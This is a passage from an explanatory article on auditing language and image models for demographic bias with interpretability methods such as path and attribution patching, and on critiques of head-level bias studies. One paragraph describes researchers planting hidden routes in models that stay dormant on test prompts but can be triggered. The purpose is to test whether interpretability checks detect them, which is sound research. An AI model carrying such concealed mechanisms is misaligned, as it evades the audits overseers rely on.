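2. Run the woman's application with all heads frozen at the values from her own normal run, except the early head, which gets its value from the man's run.
3. Record the query, key or value that the late head would compute in this run.
4. Run the woman's application once more with nothing frozen, replacing only that query, key or value with the recorded one.
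5. Compare the logit difference with her normal −1.

If patching the early head moves the logit difference from −1 to 1, and patching only its path to the late head's values moves it from −1 to 0.6, then most of the early head's effect probably runs through the late head. Step 2 recomputes the feed-forward layers, so the path includes any route through them.

Wang and colleagues used this method to explain how GPT-2 Small predicts which name comes next in a sentence. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 heads each. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop together, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model scores the right name (here "Mary") above the repeated one ("John") in 99.3% of such cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those,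 and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

They then mean-ablated everything outside the circuit except the feed-forward layers, which they left intact throughout. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did for random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which their logit differences diverged by up to 3.09. The circuit was therefore nearly sufficient for the task but left out parts that the full model could use.

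The explanation did make a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of cases where the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. An auditor could likewise use a proposed bias circuit to predict which new applications the model will treat unequally. Successful predictions are persuasive to people who do not trust the internal evidence, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found their examples without the circuit.

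The later paper *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the technique to hypotheses about any number of paths. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) applies it to syllogisms, and *APP* (2025) automates the backward search and sets a stricter threshold for senders further from the receiver. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues add in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that high patching scores alone do not establish a circuit, and that researchers should also check that each component is necessary.

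### Gradient shortcuts

Testing every path separately is expensive. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), even GPT-2 Small has around 10,000 connections between its components, and each needs its own run for every pair of applications. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = gradient of the logit difference × (man's value − woman's value)

In the woman's run, the gradient gives the slope of the logit difference with respect to each number in a head's output. The auditor multiplies each slope by the change a patch would make to that number and adds up the products. One backward pass gives the slopes for all heads, and edge attribution patching does the same for connections between components.

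The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the two values, which is badly wrong for softmax. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 8, so the first gets a weight of 0.9997. If the patch reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is almost zero, so the estimated fall is only 0.003. *AtP* (2024) calculates the real change in attention weights and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. Another fix is to average the gradients at several points between the two inputs.

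*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) favours attribution patching for finding circuits, but the method's estimates for individual connections correlated only weakly with the results of real patching (R² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. In GPT-2 Small's name task, head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, so an auditor who examined only the top 20 from attribution patching would have missed it.

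Their remedy is to screen all heads quickly, flag those whose estimates look unstable, and correct those estimates with a second-order term, which accounts for changes in the slope. With this correction, head 4.11 rose to 12th. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 65 times the size of GPT-2 Small, a multi-step version cut the average error for the five most important components from 19.8% to 3.5% on the name task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall. An auditor can use gradients to make a generous shortlist, but should run real patches for any head named in the audit report.

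### Values the model never normally produces

When the auditor puts the man's value for one head into the woman's run, the later layers receive a combination that real applications may never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions, including simply adding the average difference between two groups, push internal values away from their natural distribution. Tripathy and Buckmann's push of up to 40 times the natural difference is an extreme case. Such departures are often harmless, but they may activate a route that the model never uses on real inputs, and the patch then produces the expected answer for the wrong reason.

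This is hard to detect because nobody has a list of the routes a real model uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided the problem by planting hidden routes in four models of up to seven billion parameters. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate the routes. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

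Measuring how far a patched value lies from normal ones is an unreliable safeguard. On the pronoun task, two such measures were worse than chance at identifying which successful patches had worked through a planted route. Those patches tended to lie closer to the normal values than genuine patches did. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score other models' answers, flags patched values by a third measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the numbers. Liu and Chen found this measure inconsistent across models and tasks, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a patch is genuine.

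A better check was to hold later neurons within their range in natural runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect remained. This worked well when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was abnormal.

Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one method on a grammar task. That method searches the model's internal values for a direction that changes the answer, and Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the directions most likely to be genuine. Copying a head's whole output from a real application is probably safer than such a search, but their check could not have detected abnormal combinations of neurons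 that were each within their normal range.

### Probability and logit difference

How far a patch moves the probability of "Good" depends on the starting point as well as the size of the head's effect, so probability is a less reliable measure of that effect than logit difference, even though a bank will understand it more easily. If the model chooses only between "Good" and "Bad", a logit difference of −1 means a 27% chance of "Good", 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%. The patch in the loan example raises the logit difference from −1 to 1, which closes half of the gap in logit difference but 68% of the gap in probability. Suppose the reverse patch lowers the man's logit difference from 3 to 1. This also closes half of the gap in logit difference, but only 32% of the gap in probability.

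Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They trust the logit difference most, partly because each head adds to the residual stream and so contributes roughly additively to the logit difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used both measures to locate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and the last token of the subject's name appeared much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Probability can also miss components that push against the right answer.

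Counting flipped decisions is even cruder, because a head that moves the logit difference from −1 to −0.1 gets no credit, while one that moves it from −0.1 to 0.1 gets full credit. The count may be the right measure of harm to applicants, but it is a poor way to find the heads responsible.

The logit difference also has a weakness. A patch that only damages the model may leave it with no preference between "Good" and "Bad". The woman's logit difference then rises from −1 to 0, and the head appears to restore a quarter of the effect. The auditor should look at the two logits separately and compare the result with matched random controls.

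### Self-repair

Removing a head can change what later heads do. Wang and colleagues ablated the three main heads that copy the name to the output in GPT-2 Small. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so may teach it to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that one attention layer can compensate for another even in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

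The compensation is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text and found it common in later layers but imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70%. At that rate, an auditor who ablates a head that lowers women's logit difference by 1 would see the difference rise by only 0.3.

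Some of this repair comes from weaker suppression rather than from backup components. GPT-2 Small has heads that lower the score of a word that earlier heads have promoted. When those earlier heads are removed, the later heads suppress the word less, so it recovers some of its score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't contribute to the bias. The auditor can measure the head's direct effect by path patching from it to the output, which holds the other heads' outputs fixed so that they cannot compensate. The auditor can also ablate suspected heads in groups. Similarly, if the bank deletes a biased head, others may start to carry gender information in its place, so the bank should rerun the paired applications on the edited model before relying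 on it.

### An early compliance example

Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) applied these methods to fair-lending compliance in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They worked at Discover Financial Services, a US credit card company, but used none of its models or customer data. They asked GPT-2 Small whether customer complaints described violations of fair-lending law, a different task from rating applicants.

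The first experiment used eight prompts, including one in which a customer complained that the company had refused a payment plan "because I'm on unemployment". The correct answer was always "Yes", and the model's logit for "Yes" was higher than its logit for "No" by an average of 0.81. A model that favoured "Yes" regardless of the prompt would have done just as well. The model gave "Yes" a probability of only about 3% and "No" about 1%, so most of the probability went to other words.

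Golgoon and colleagues then calculated each head's direct contribution, meaning how far its output at the last token points towards "Yes" and away from "No". Heads 11.4, 8.9 and 6.3 contributed most towards "Yes", and heads 0.6, 11.0 and 10.7 contributed most against it. This calculation needs no intervention, but it misses heads that affect the answer through other heads.

For patching, they wrote four pairs of prompts. In the clean version, a man with a credit score of 600 qualifies for $80,000, while Mary, with the same income and a score of 800, qualifies for $40,000. The altered version replaces Mary with Joe. The model had to say whether this was a gender-based violation. When they copied clean values into the altered runs, late heads 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 had large positive effects, and 9.6 and 10.6 had large negative ones. Further patching suggested that 10.2 mattered because of the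 information it copied rather than where it attended.

These effects are large only relative to a tiny gap. The logit differences ranged from 0.010 to 0.164 on the clean prompts and from −0.072 to −0.207 on the altered ones, so the average gap between them was about 0.2, compared with 4 in the loan example. A head that restored half of the 0.2 gap would change the odds of "Yes" against "No" by roughly 10%. The paired prompts also differ in the order of the names in the sentence about income, so they do not isolate the effect of gender.

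Head 10.7 counted against "Yes" in the first experiment and in favour of it in the second. The prompts and methods both changed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to give the head a fixed role in compliance. Wang and colleagues had already found that head 9.6 copies names to the output and head 10.7 suppresses them. The patches may have picked up GPT-2 Small's general mechanism for handling names rather than knowledge of lending law. Golgoon and colleagues report no random controls that could help settle this.

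GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, and OpenAI did not train it to follow instructions or answer legal questions. Results from its heads provide almost no evidence about which heads matter in the much larger models that banks might deploy, or whether a few heads would matter at all. Golgoon and colleagues call their work a first step and leave larger models, prompts with bigger logit differences and path patching to future research. A year later, Tatsat (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Black Box* that this kind of analysis was not yet widely adopted in finance. An auditor who wants to repeat the experiment on a bank's own model should first confirm that the model distinguishes violations from lawful decisions by a clear margin, because otherwise there is no ability for patching to locate.

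## Studies that trace demographic bias to attention heads

The search for bias in individual heads began with gender stereotypes in GPT-2. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed their method from the statistics of drug trials. A drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. Mediation analysis separates the direct effect from the indirect one. In the language model, changing a word corresponds to giving the drug, and an attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

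One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the model takes "she" to be the nurse, "was caring" is a likely continuation. If it takes "she" to be the farmer, "was screaming" is more likely. The researchers divided the probability of "was screaming" by that of "was caring" to get a ratio, y, and then changed "she" to "he":

total effect = y(with "he") / y(with "she") − 1

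A model that associates nurses with women will tend to link "he" to the farmer, so the swap raises y and the total effect is positive. To test one head, Vig and colleagues left "she" in the text but gave the head the attention weights it would have had with "he". The resulting rise in y is the head's indirect effect. This method is activation patching applied only to the head's attention weights.

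In GPT-2 Small, patching just 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. The first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. An untrained copy of the model showed no such pattern, so the architecture alone does not produce it. The heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, which suggests that they acted fairly independently.

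Ten heads were enough to match the full effect, but many of the other heads also mattered because they reduced it. If some heads raise the total by 0.3 and others lower it by 0.1, the full effect is 0.2, and a few heads from the first group can match it. Vig and colleagues dropped the prompts where the swap worked against the stereotype, along with the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 prompts for GPT-2 Small, with an average total effect of 0.249, compared with 0.115 over all 160. Dropping prompts helps a researcher study a mechanism, but an auditor who reported the filtered figure would more than double the apparent bias.

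The result held less well for BERT-type models, which fill in blanks and have no single obvious way to score a multi-word continuation. In a large BERT model, the effect looked concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method and spread out under another.

### Scoring heads by their slope

Patching every head takes many runs, so later researchers used gradients to rank heads. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, attached an imaginary volume control, m, to each head, where 1 leaves the head alone and 0 switches it off. They then calculated how a measure of bias responds to a small turn of the control:

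bias score of a head = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, measures whether the model's vectors for words stereotyped as female, such as "emotional", lie closer to its vectors for female words than to those for male words. It compares the result with that for words stereotyped as male, and 0 means no difference. Slightly turning down a head with a positive score should reduce the bias.

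In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores, and they were scattered across all the layers. Yang and colleagues switched off different sets and measured SEAT again, along with pseudo-perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text:

| BERT heads switched off | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the most negative scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
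| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| all 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |

Switching off the three top-ranked heads reduces measured bias more than switching off three random ones, so the ranking clearly identifies heads that have something to do with bias. But the reduction is only about 10%, and switching off another 42 heads removes no more bias and damages the model. Yang and colleagues' table fits better with most of the bias sitting elsewhere, or with other heads compensating for the ones switched off, than with their inference that bias sits mostly in a small set of heads.

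They also checked the heads with a second measure, how much higher a probability BERT gives "she" than "he" in sentences about a topic, and it partly confirmed the ranking. On mathematics versus the arts, switching off the top ten heads cut the bias from 1.23 to 0.86. On career versus family, switching off those ten left the bias at 1.39, and switching off all 45 raised it to 1.57.

Another experiment compared attention in 500 Reddit sentences before and after swapping the gender word. In one sentence, a high-scoring head processing "emotional" gave "women" a normalised weight of 0.0167 and "men" a weight of 0.0073. On average, high-scoring heads showed this difference and the others did not, which is evidence only of a difference in attention.

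Yang and colleagues applied the same scoring to GPT-2 and two Llama 2 models, and their result has encouraged others to look for such heads. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), for example, cites it to support a search for them in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines whether scores like this measure bias at all.

Switching off a whole head also removes whatever useful work it does. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, introduced a method called ROBIN that removes only a small part of the head's output. The test data were 1,584 pairs of sentences from WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in stereotyped jobs, which differed only in their gendered pronouns. ROBIN works in two stages:

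1. For each sentence, measure how sensitive the model's confidence in the pronoun is to each head's attention weights. Rank the heads by a score that combines the average sensitivity with the average squared sensitivity. The second term favours heads that react strongly to a few sentences.
2. For each of the top 20 heads, record how its output changes between "he" and "she" in up to 400 pairs. Find the four directions that best capture those changes, and subtract the part of the head's output that lies along them.

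If a head's output were (3, 4) and the gender direction were the first axis, removing that direction would leave (0, 4), while zeroing the whole head would leave (0, 0). In general, if the rows of a matrix V are the directions to remove, an output x becomes x′ = x − VᵀVx.

Jahan measured bias as the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the model's confidence in the two pronouns. Both methods in the table below changed 20 heads. Lower language-modelling scores are better, but the scores are comparable only within a row.

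| Model | Gap: original | Gap: heads zeroed | Gap: ROBIN | Language score: original | Language score: heads zeroed | Language score: ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

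Zeroing heads sometimes closed more of the gap, but ROBIN damaged the model's language far less. The two methods' rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so most of the difference probably comes from what each method removes.

The evidence that ROBIN makes a model fairer is weaker. Jahan used the WinoBias pairs to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result. On StereoSet, a separate test where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, GPT-2, BERT and DistilGPT-2 all moved away from 50, with GPT-2 going from 60.16 to 61.68. The gap between the two pronouns is also a flawed measure because it shrinks whenever a model becomes less sure of both. If confidence in "he" and "she" falls from 60% and 20% to 15% and 5%, the gap drops from 40 to 10, although the model still prefers "he" by three to one. Jahan presents ROBIN as a source of candidate locations and does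 not claim a causal explanation. Removing the same number of directions from 20 random heads would be a natural next test.

### Scores built from attention weights

Two studies from 2025 use attention weights themselves to decide where to intervene. In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025) gave models questions with no right answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The bias ratio, b, is the probability of the model's preferred answer divided by the probability of the other, so b is 1 when both answers are equally likely. They averaged exp(1 − b) over the questions to get a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal.

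The ATLAS method locates bias in layers rather than individual heads. For each layer, it averages the attention from the last token to the preferred answer across all heads, then picks the three layers with the highest averages. It scales down the attention to that answer in those layers, trying several strengths for each question and keeping the one that brings b closest to 1.

On questions about age, this raised the score of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, from 0.309 to 0.746. If the ratio were the same for every question, it would have fallen from about 2.2 to about 1.3. Averaged over all the test sets, the score rose by 0.313 for GPT-J, 0.190 for GPT-2 XL, 0.173 for Llama 2 and 0.127 for Llama 3. The text remained about as fluent. Scaling the attention in three random layers, or in layers from the middle or bottom of the ranking, helped less. Adiga and colleagues conclude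 that bias is concentrated in roughly the last third of the network.

A more ordinary explanation is that layers that attend strongly to the preferred answer just before the model gives it may simply retrieve answers, biased or not. One of the paper's own comparisons suggests this. Choosing layers by the difference in attention between the two people seems like a better way to find bias, but it worked less well, scoring 0.609 on the age questions. An auditor could test this explanation by adding a sentence that settles the question, such as one in which the grandson asks for help with the app. If scaling down the same layers weakens the correct answer just as much, they are not specific to bias.

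Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, do rank individual heads. They use multiple-choice questions like the one about the grandfather, with "Unknown" as the correct answer, and ask each question with and without the background story. Their Context Influence (CI) score measures how much the story changes the model's answer:

CI = Σ P(answer with story) × [log P(answer with story) − log P(answer without story)]

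The sum runs over the possible answers. Next, the researchers record each head's largest attention weight on each question and correlate it with the CI score. They target heads with a strong correlation, positive or negative, in several categories of bias. They shrink those heads' query, key and value matrices in proportion to the correlation, then train the model a little further on balanced examples.

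The CI score doesn't distinguish stereotyped answers from fair ones. Suppose a model without the story gives each of three answers a probability of one third. If the story raises the fair answer, "Unknown", to 80% and lowers the others to 10% each, CI is 0.46. CI is also 0.46 if the story instead raises the stereotyped answer, "My daughter", to 80% and lowers the others to 10% each. A head that correlates with CI may therefore just be processing information from the story.

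The attention measure in the correlation also needs care. In a language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so it always gives itself a weight of 1. The largest weight in any head's full table is therefore always 1 and cannot correlate with anything. An auditor who reused this measure would have to leave out at least the first token.

Hossain and colleagues tested five models and report reductions in bias of up to 37%, 32% and 33% on three benchmarks, and gains of up to 10% on a general reasoning test. These figures reflect the combined effect of shrinking the heads and the extra training. Training on balanced examples would probably reduce bias whichever heads the researchers had chosen, so the results provide little evidence of whether they found the right ones.

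### Doctors and nurses in an image model

The most complete head-level bias audit so far examines images. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a type of model that places pictures and short texts in one shared space. It classifies a photo by finding the profession whose description lies closest to it in that space. They used 25,416 photos of people in 42 professions from FACET, a benchmark with labels for apparent gender and age. CLIP identified the right profession in 64.30% of the photos.

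The model's mistakes depended on gender. It labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of the male doctors, and recognised only 13.4% of the women as doctors, against 37.2% of the men. It also labelled 20.1% of the male nurses as doctors, against 3.1% of the female nurses. The labels differed by gender more than chance would explain in 19 of the 42 professions, and by age in only seven.

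Yasser and colleagues summarise such differences with Cramér's V. Take all the photos of one profession and count how often the model gives each label to each group. Then work out the counts you would expect if both groups got the same mix of labels. The chi-squared statistic, χ², adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the cells, and

V = √( χ² / (N × (k − 1)) )

where N is the number of photos and k is the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. With two genders, k − 1 is 1. V is 0 when the groups get identical mixes of labels and 1 when they have no label in common.

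Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 female doctors and 40 of 100 male doctors as nurses, and calls the rest doctors. If it treated both groups equally, you would expect 60 nurses and 40 doctors in each. Each count is off by 20, so χ² is 400/60 + 400/60 + 400/40 + 400/40 = 33.3, and V is √(33.3/200) = 0.41. The actual V for doctors was 0.399.

V has no sign, so it does not show which group fares worse, and it does not measure whether the labels are correct. Chance also raises it above 0. With 359 photos (the number of doctors) spread over ten labels and no true gender difference, V would typically be around 0.15, so a V of 0.15 in a small class is not by itself evidence of mild bias.

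The final image vector is a sum of contributions from all the heads and feed-forward layers, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible by examining each head's contribution. The encoder has 384 heads, in 24 layers of 16, but the researchers concentrated on the last four layers. For each head and profession, they averaged the head's contribution over all the photos and compared the average with the vectors for descriptions of the profession and of a male, female or non-binary person. They flagged a head if one gender description stood out from the next by a set margin and the head had a minimum connection to the profession.

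The researchers mean-ablated the four heads that passed, replacing their outputs with averages over all the photos. Averaged over the affected professions, V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly, to 64.72%. As a control, they ablated four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. V stayed at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and accuracy averaged 64.16%.

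Among doctors, the change was much larger, and head 23.4, in the final layer, produced most of it:

| Heads ablated | V for doctors | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| 23.4 only | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| all four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

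After the ablation, the model labeled most of the women it had stopped calling nurses as doctors, so the ablation did more than randomize the labels. A separate method that describes each head in words also linked head 23.4 to gender, with phrases such as "A photo of a woman".

The random control is better than most studies offer, but the comparison is not quite fair. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of their two thresholds, kept the one that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy, and then reported V on the same photos, a circularity they acknowledge. They ran no such search for the random heads. Since the drop was more than nine times the standard deviation of the random draws, the search probably doesn't explain all of it, but testing on a second set of photos would have settled the question.

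The ablation also changed only each head's contribution to the final sum, so it left out any effect the head has through later layers. This hardly matters for head 23.4, which is in the last layer, but switching off the two heads in layer 21 in a running model might give a different result.

#### Moving the bias instead of removing it

Yasser and colleagues warn against treating ablation as a repair, because removing a head that pushes predictions towards one gender can push them towards another. In their results, for example, the model recognised 41.5% of male craftsmen and 31.6% of female ones before the ablation, and 38.6% of the men and 41.1% of the women afterwards. A gap of about ten points in favour of men became a gap of 2.5 points in favour of women. With 158 women in the class, a gap that small could be chance, but V alone would not have shown the reversal.

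The side effects extended to other professions. Accuracy improved in 11 of the 19 affected professions, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. The largest drop was for nurses, at 5.4 percentage points, because the model had been identifying some of them correctly by labelling women in medical settings as nurses.

ATLAS produced a similar result. After the intervention, GPT-J's preferences on the age questions were weaker, but in 59.4% of cases they had switched to the other person. An auditor who checks a repair should therefore report the direction of the remaining gap for every group, as well as its size.

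### How concentrated the bias is

The CLIP study is good evidence that gender bias can be concentrated in very few heads, but "concentrated" describes only the part of the bias that the chosen heads account for. For doctors, head 23.4 alone produced 87% of the reduction in V achieved with all four heads. The four heads together still left V at 0.212, a little over half its original value, and across the affected professions they reduced it by only 5%. Similarly, in BERT, three heads reduced the measured bias as much as 45 did, but about 90% of it remained.

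Age bias in CLIP was harder to trace to specific heads. The same procedure flagged three heads, but ablating them lowered the average V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, where the model recognised 89.3% of the young and 44.8% of the old, V rose from 0.238 to 0.247, though there were only 29 older guards. Yasser and colleagues suggest that the model encodes age more diffusely than gender, but they don't rule out that their scoring method works poorly for age.

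Head 23.4 was also one of the three age heads. Ablating those three reduced the V for gender by 0.015, nearly as much as the 0.019 reduction from ablating the gender heads. An auditor who had looked only at age would have called 23.4 an age head, even though it mostly affects gender.

The studies also differ on which layers contain the heads most linked to bias. Vig and colleagues found the strongest heads in the middle of GPT-2, Yang and colleagues found high scores throughout BERT, and Adiga and colleagues point to the last third of their models. The models and tasks differ, but the methods alone could produce much of the disagreement. A score based on attention from the last token tends to favour the layers where a model assembles its answer.

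Even within a single model, the components that appear to carry a bias can depend on the test. When Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 simpler prompts such as "The nurse said that", and patched individual neurons (single numbers in a token's vector) instead of heads, the largest effects came from the word vectors and the first layer. For GPT-2 Small, the separate effects of all the neurons added up to only 4.0, while patching them together had an effect of 112.3, so testing them one at a time would have missed nearly all of the combined effect. An auditor who reports that a few heads carry a bias should specify the test used and how much of the bias remains without those heads.

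### Testing one setting and certifying another

Banks usually use a model for more than one purpose. An auditor might find the attention heads that cause a gender gap in car loans, see the gap close when the bank disables them, and then have to decide whether to approve the model for mortgages too.

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, came closest to testing this directly. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, how much to offer for an item such as a car or a piano, and varied only the seller's name. They used 64 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people, and ran each prompt 100 times. The model suggested lower offers to sellers with Black names. For the ten products with the largest gaps, out of 30, the difference averaged −0.59 standard deviations.

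They then looked for parts of the model that respond especially to Black names, and set those parts to zero. For heads, the score was the highest attention weight from any later token to the name. For neurons, it was activation multiplied by weight. They chose the parts to remove in three ways, and always measured the result on the original ten products:

| Where the researchers found the parts to remove | Remaining gap, neurons removed | Remaining gap, heads removed |
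|---|---|---|
| nothing removed | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| the same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| all of the other nine products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| nine prompts about services, leisure and personal finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Removing attention heads closed about 71% of the gap when the researchers had identified the heads using the same product, 47% when they had used other products, and 3% when they had used different kinds of question. Removing neurons closed more of the gap in all three cases, but the effect also shrank, from slightly more than 100% to 37%. At least 98% of the answers stayed within a plausible range, so the model was still usable. Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly a general feature of the model and partly specific to the context.

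The study's design may explain some of this decline. To find parts that generalise, the researchers kept only those listed for all nine prompts. This shorter list meant that they removed less of the model, which would normally close less of the gap. A comparison that removed the same number of parts each time would separate the two explanations.

The finding that removing neurons works better than removing heads is also less general than it looks. The head score relies on attention weights, which are a poor measure of influence. The selection rule took the top 40 heads for Black names and excluded only those in the top five for white names, so it would have picked 35 heads even if every head had responded identically to both sets of names. The neuron rule has the same flaw. The experiment therefore compares two rough ways of choosing what to remove, and a better head score might have narrowed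 the difference.

Whatever the reason, a fix that worked on the kind of question researchers developed it on did almost nothing on another kind. The auditor therefore can't assume that a fix developed on other questions will work on the mortgage decision. The evidence that findings do carry over comes from much more similar settings. Vig and colleagues found that largely the same heads mattered on two sets of pronoun sentences, and head 23.4 in CLIP affected craftsmen as well as doctors. Without testing, nobody can tell whether car loans and mortgages are as similar as a car and a piano, where about two-thirds of the benefit survived, or less similar.

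A simple test is to hold back some mortgage applications while searching for heads in the car loans, apply the fix, and then run paired mortgage applications through the edited model. If the gap stays closed, the auditor has direct evidence that the fix works for mortgages. If it reopens, the auditor has to repeat the search on mortgages. The fix also needs testing when the demographic signal changes, because one developed on the word "female" may not work on first names.

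Ma and colleagues studied only prompts that showed a large gap, so their results are about whether repairs transfer between settings. They don't show how often a model that treats people equally in one setting treats them unequally in another. But if part of a bias is specific to its context, an auditor has little reason to assume that a clean result on car loans also holds for mortgages. A certificate should therefore list the products, the protected attribute, how applications revealed it, and the model version, and leave every other use uncertified. Ma and colleagues also argue that whoever deploys a general-purpose model, here the bank, should bear part of the legal liability, because the developer cannot anticipate every use.

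## Does a bias score for a head measure bias?

Most of the studies above score every head, then test the highest scorers by switching them off. If measured bias falls, they conclude that those heads are biased. But the score could track something that merely accompanies bias, and a fall in measured bias would not reveal this. The closest look so far comes from DiffHeads, a debiasing method from 2025, and a later attempt to reproduce it.

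### How DiffHeads picks its heads

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, first collected 2,516 questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women". They put each question to chat models twice, asking once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. In all eight models, reasoning reduced the rate of unfair answers to single questions by 62% to 92%.

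Another language model judged the answers, counting a refusal to choose as fair and picking one of the groups as unfair. A model that picked men half the time and women half the time would therefore be rated 100% unfair, although it favours neither. The measure reflects a model's willingness to choose between groups more than a systematic preference for one of them.

Han and colleagues proposed that a few heads drive the unfair answers when the model replies directly, and that these heads lie dormant when it reasons first. To find them, they gave each head a score for each answer:

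S = average over the answer's tokens of [max(0, o · r)]²

The head adds a vector o to the residual stream at each token, and r is a reference direction built from the first few tokens of the answer. To compute the score, negative values of o · r are set to zero, and the squares are averaged over the tokens. If o · r is 2, 1, −3 and 0 over four tokens, the squares are 4, 1, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.25. A head scores highly if it keeps pushing the residual stream in the direction set by the start of the answer.

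They computed the scores separately for unfair and fair answers and put the heads in each layer on a common scale. They then masked the heads that ranked near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, using zero ablation at every token. The table shows the percentage of unfair answers when the models had to reply directly. In the two-turn version, the groups' names come in a second message.

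| Questions and model | Original | Random heads masked | DiffHeads' heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| One turn, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Two turns, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Two turns, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

Overall, unfairness fell by 49.4% when the models answered directly and by 40.3% when they reasoned step by step. Han and colleagues describe the loss in the models' other abilities as minimal, though Llama's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 58.8% to 52.1%.

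One of the paper's experiments fits the dormancy idea badly. In Qwen's last layer, masking the heads linked to unfair answers changed the unfairness rate by up to 18 points with direct answers and by up to 60 points with step-by-step reasoning. If the heads were dormant during step-by-step reasoning, masking them should have had a smaller effect there. The paper also describes both changes as increases, although a debiasing method should reduce unfairness.

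### Suspicion falls on length

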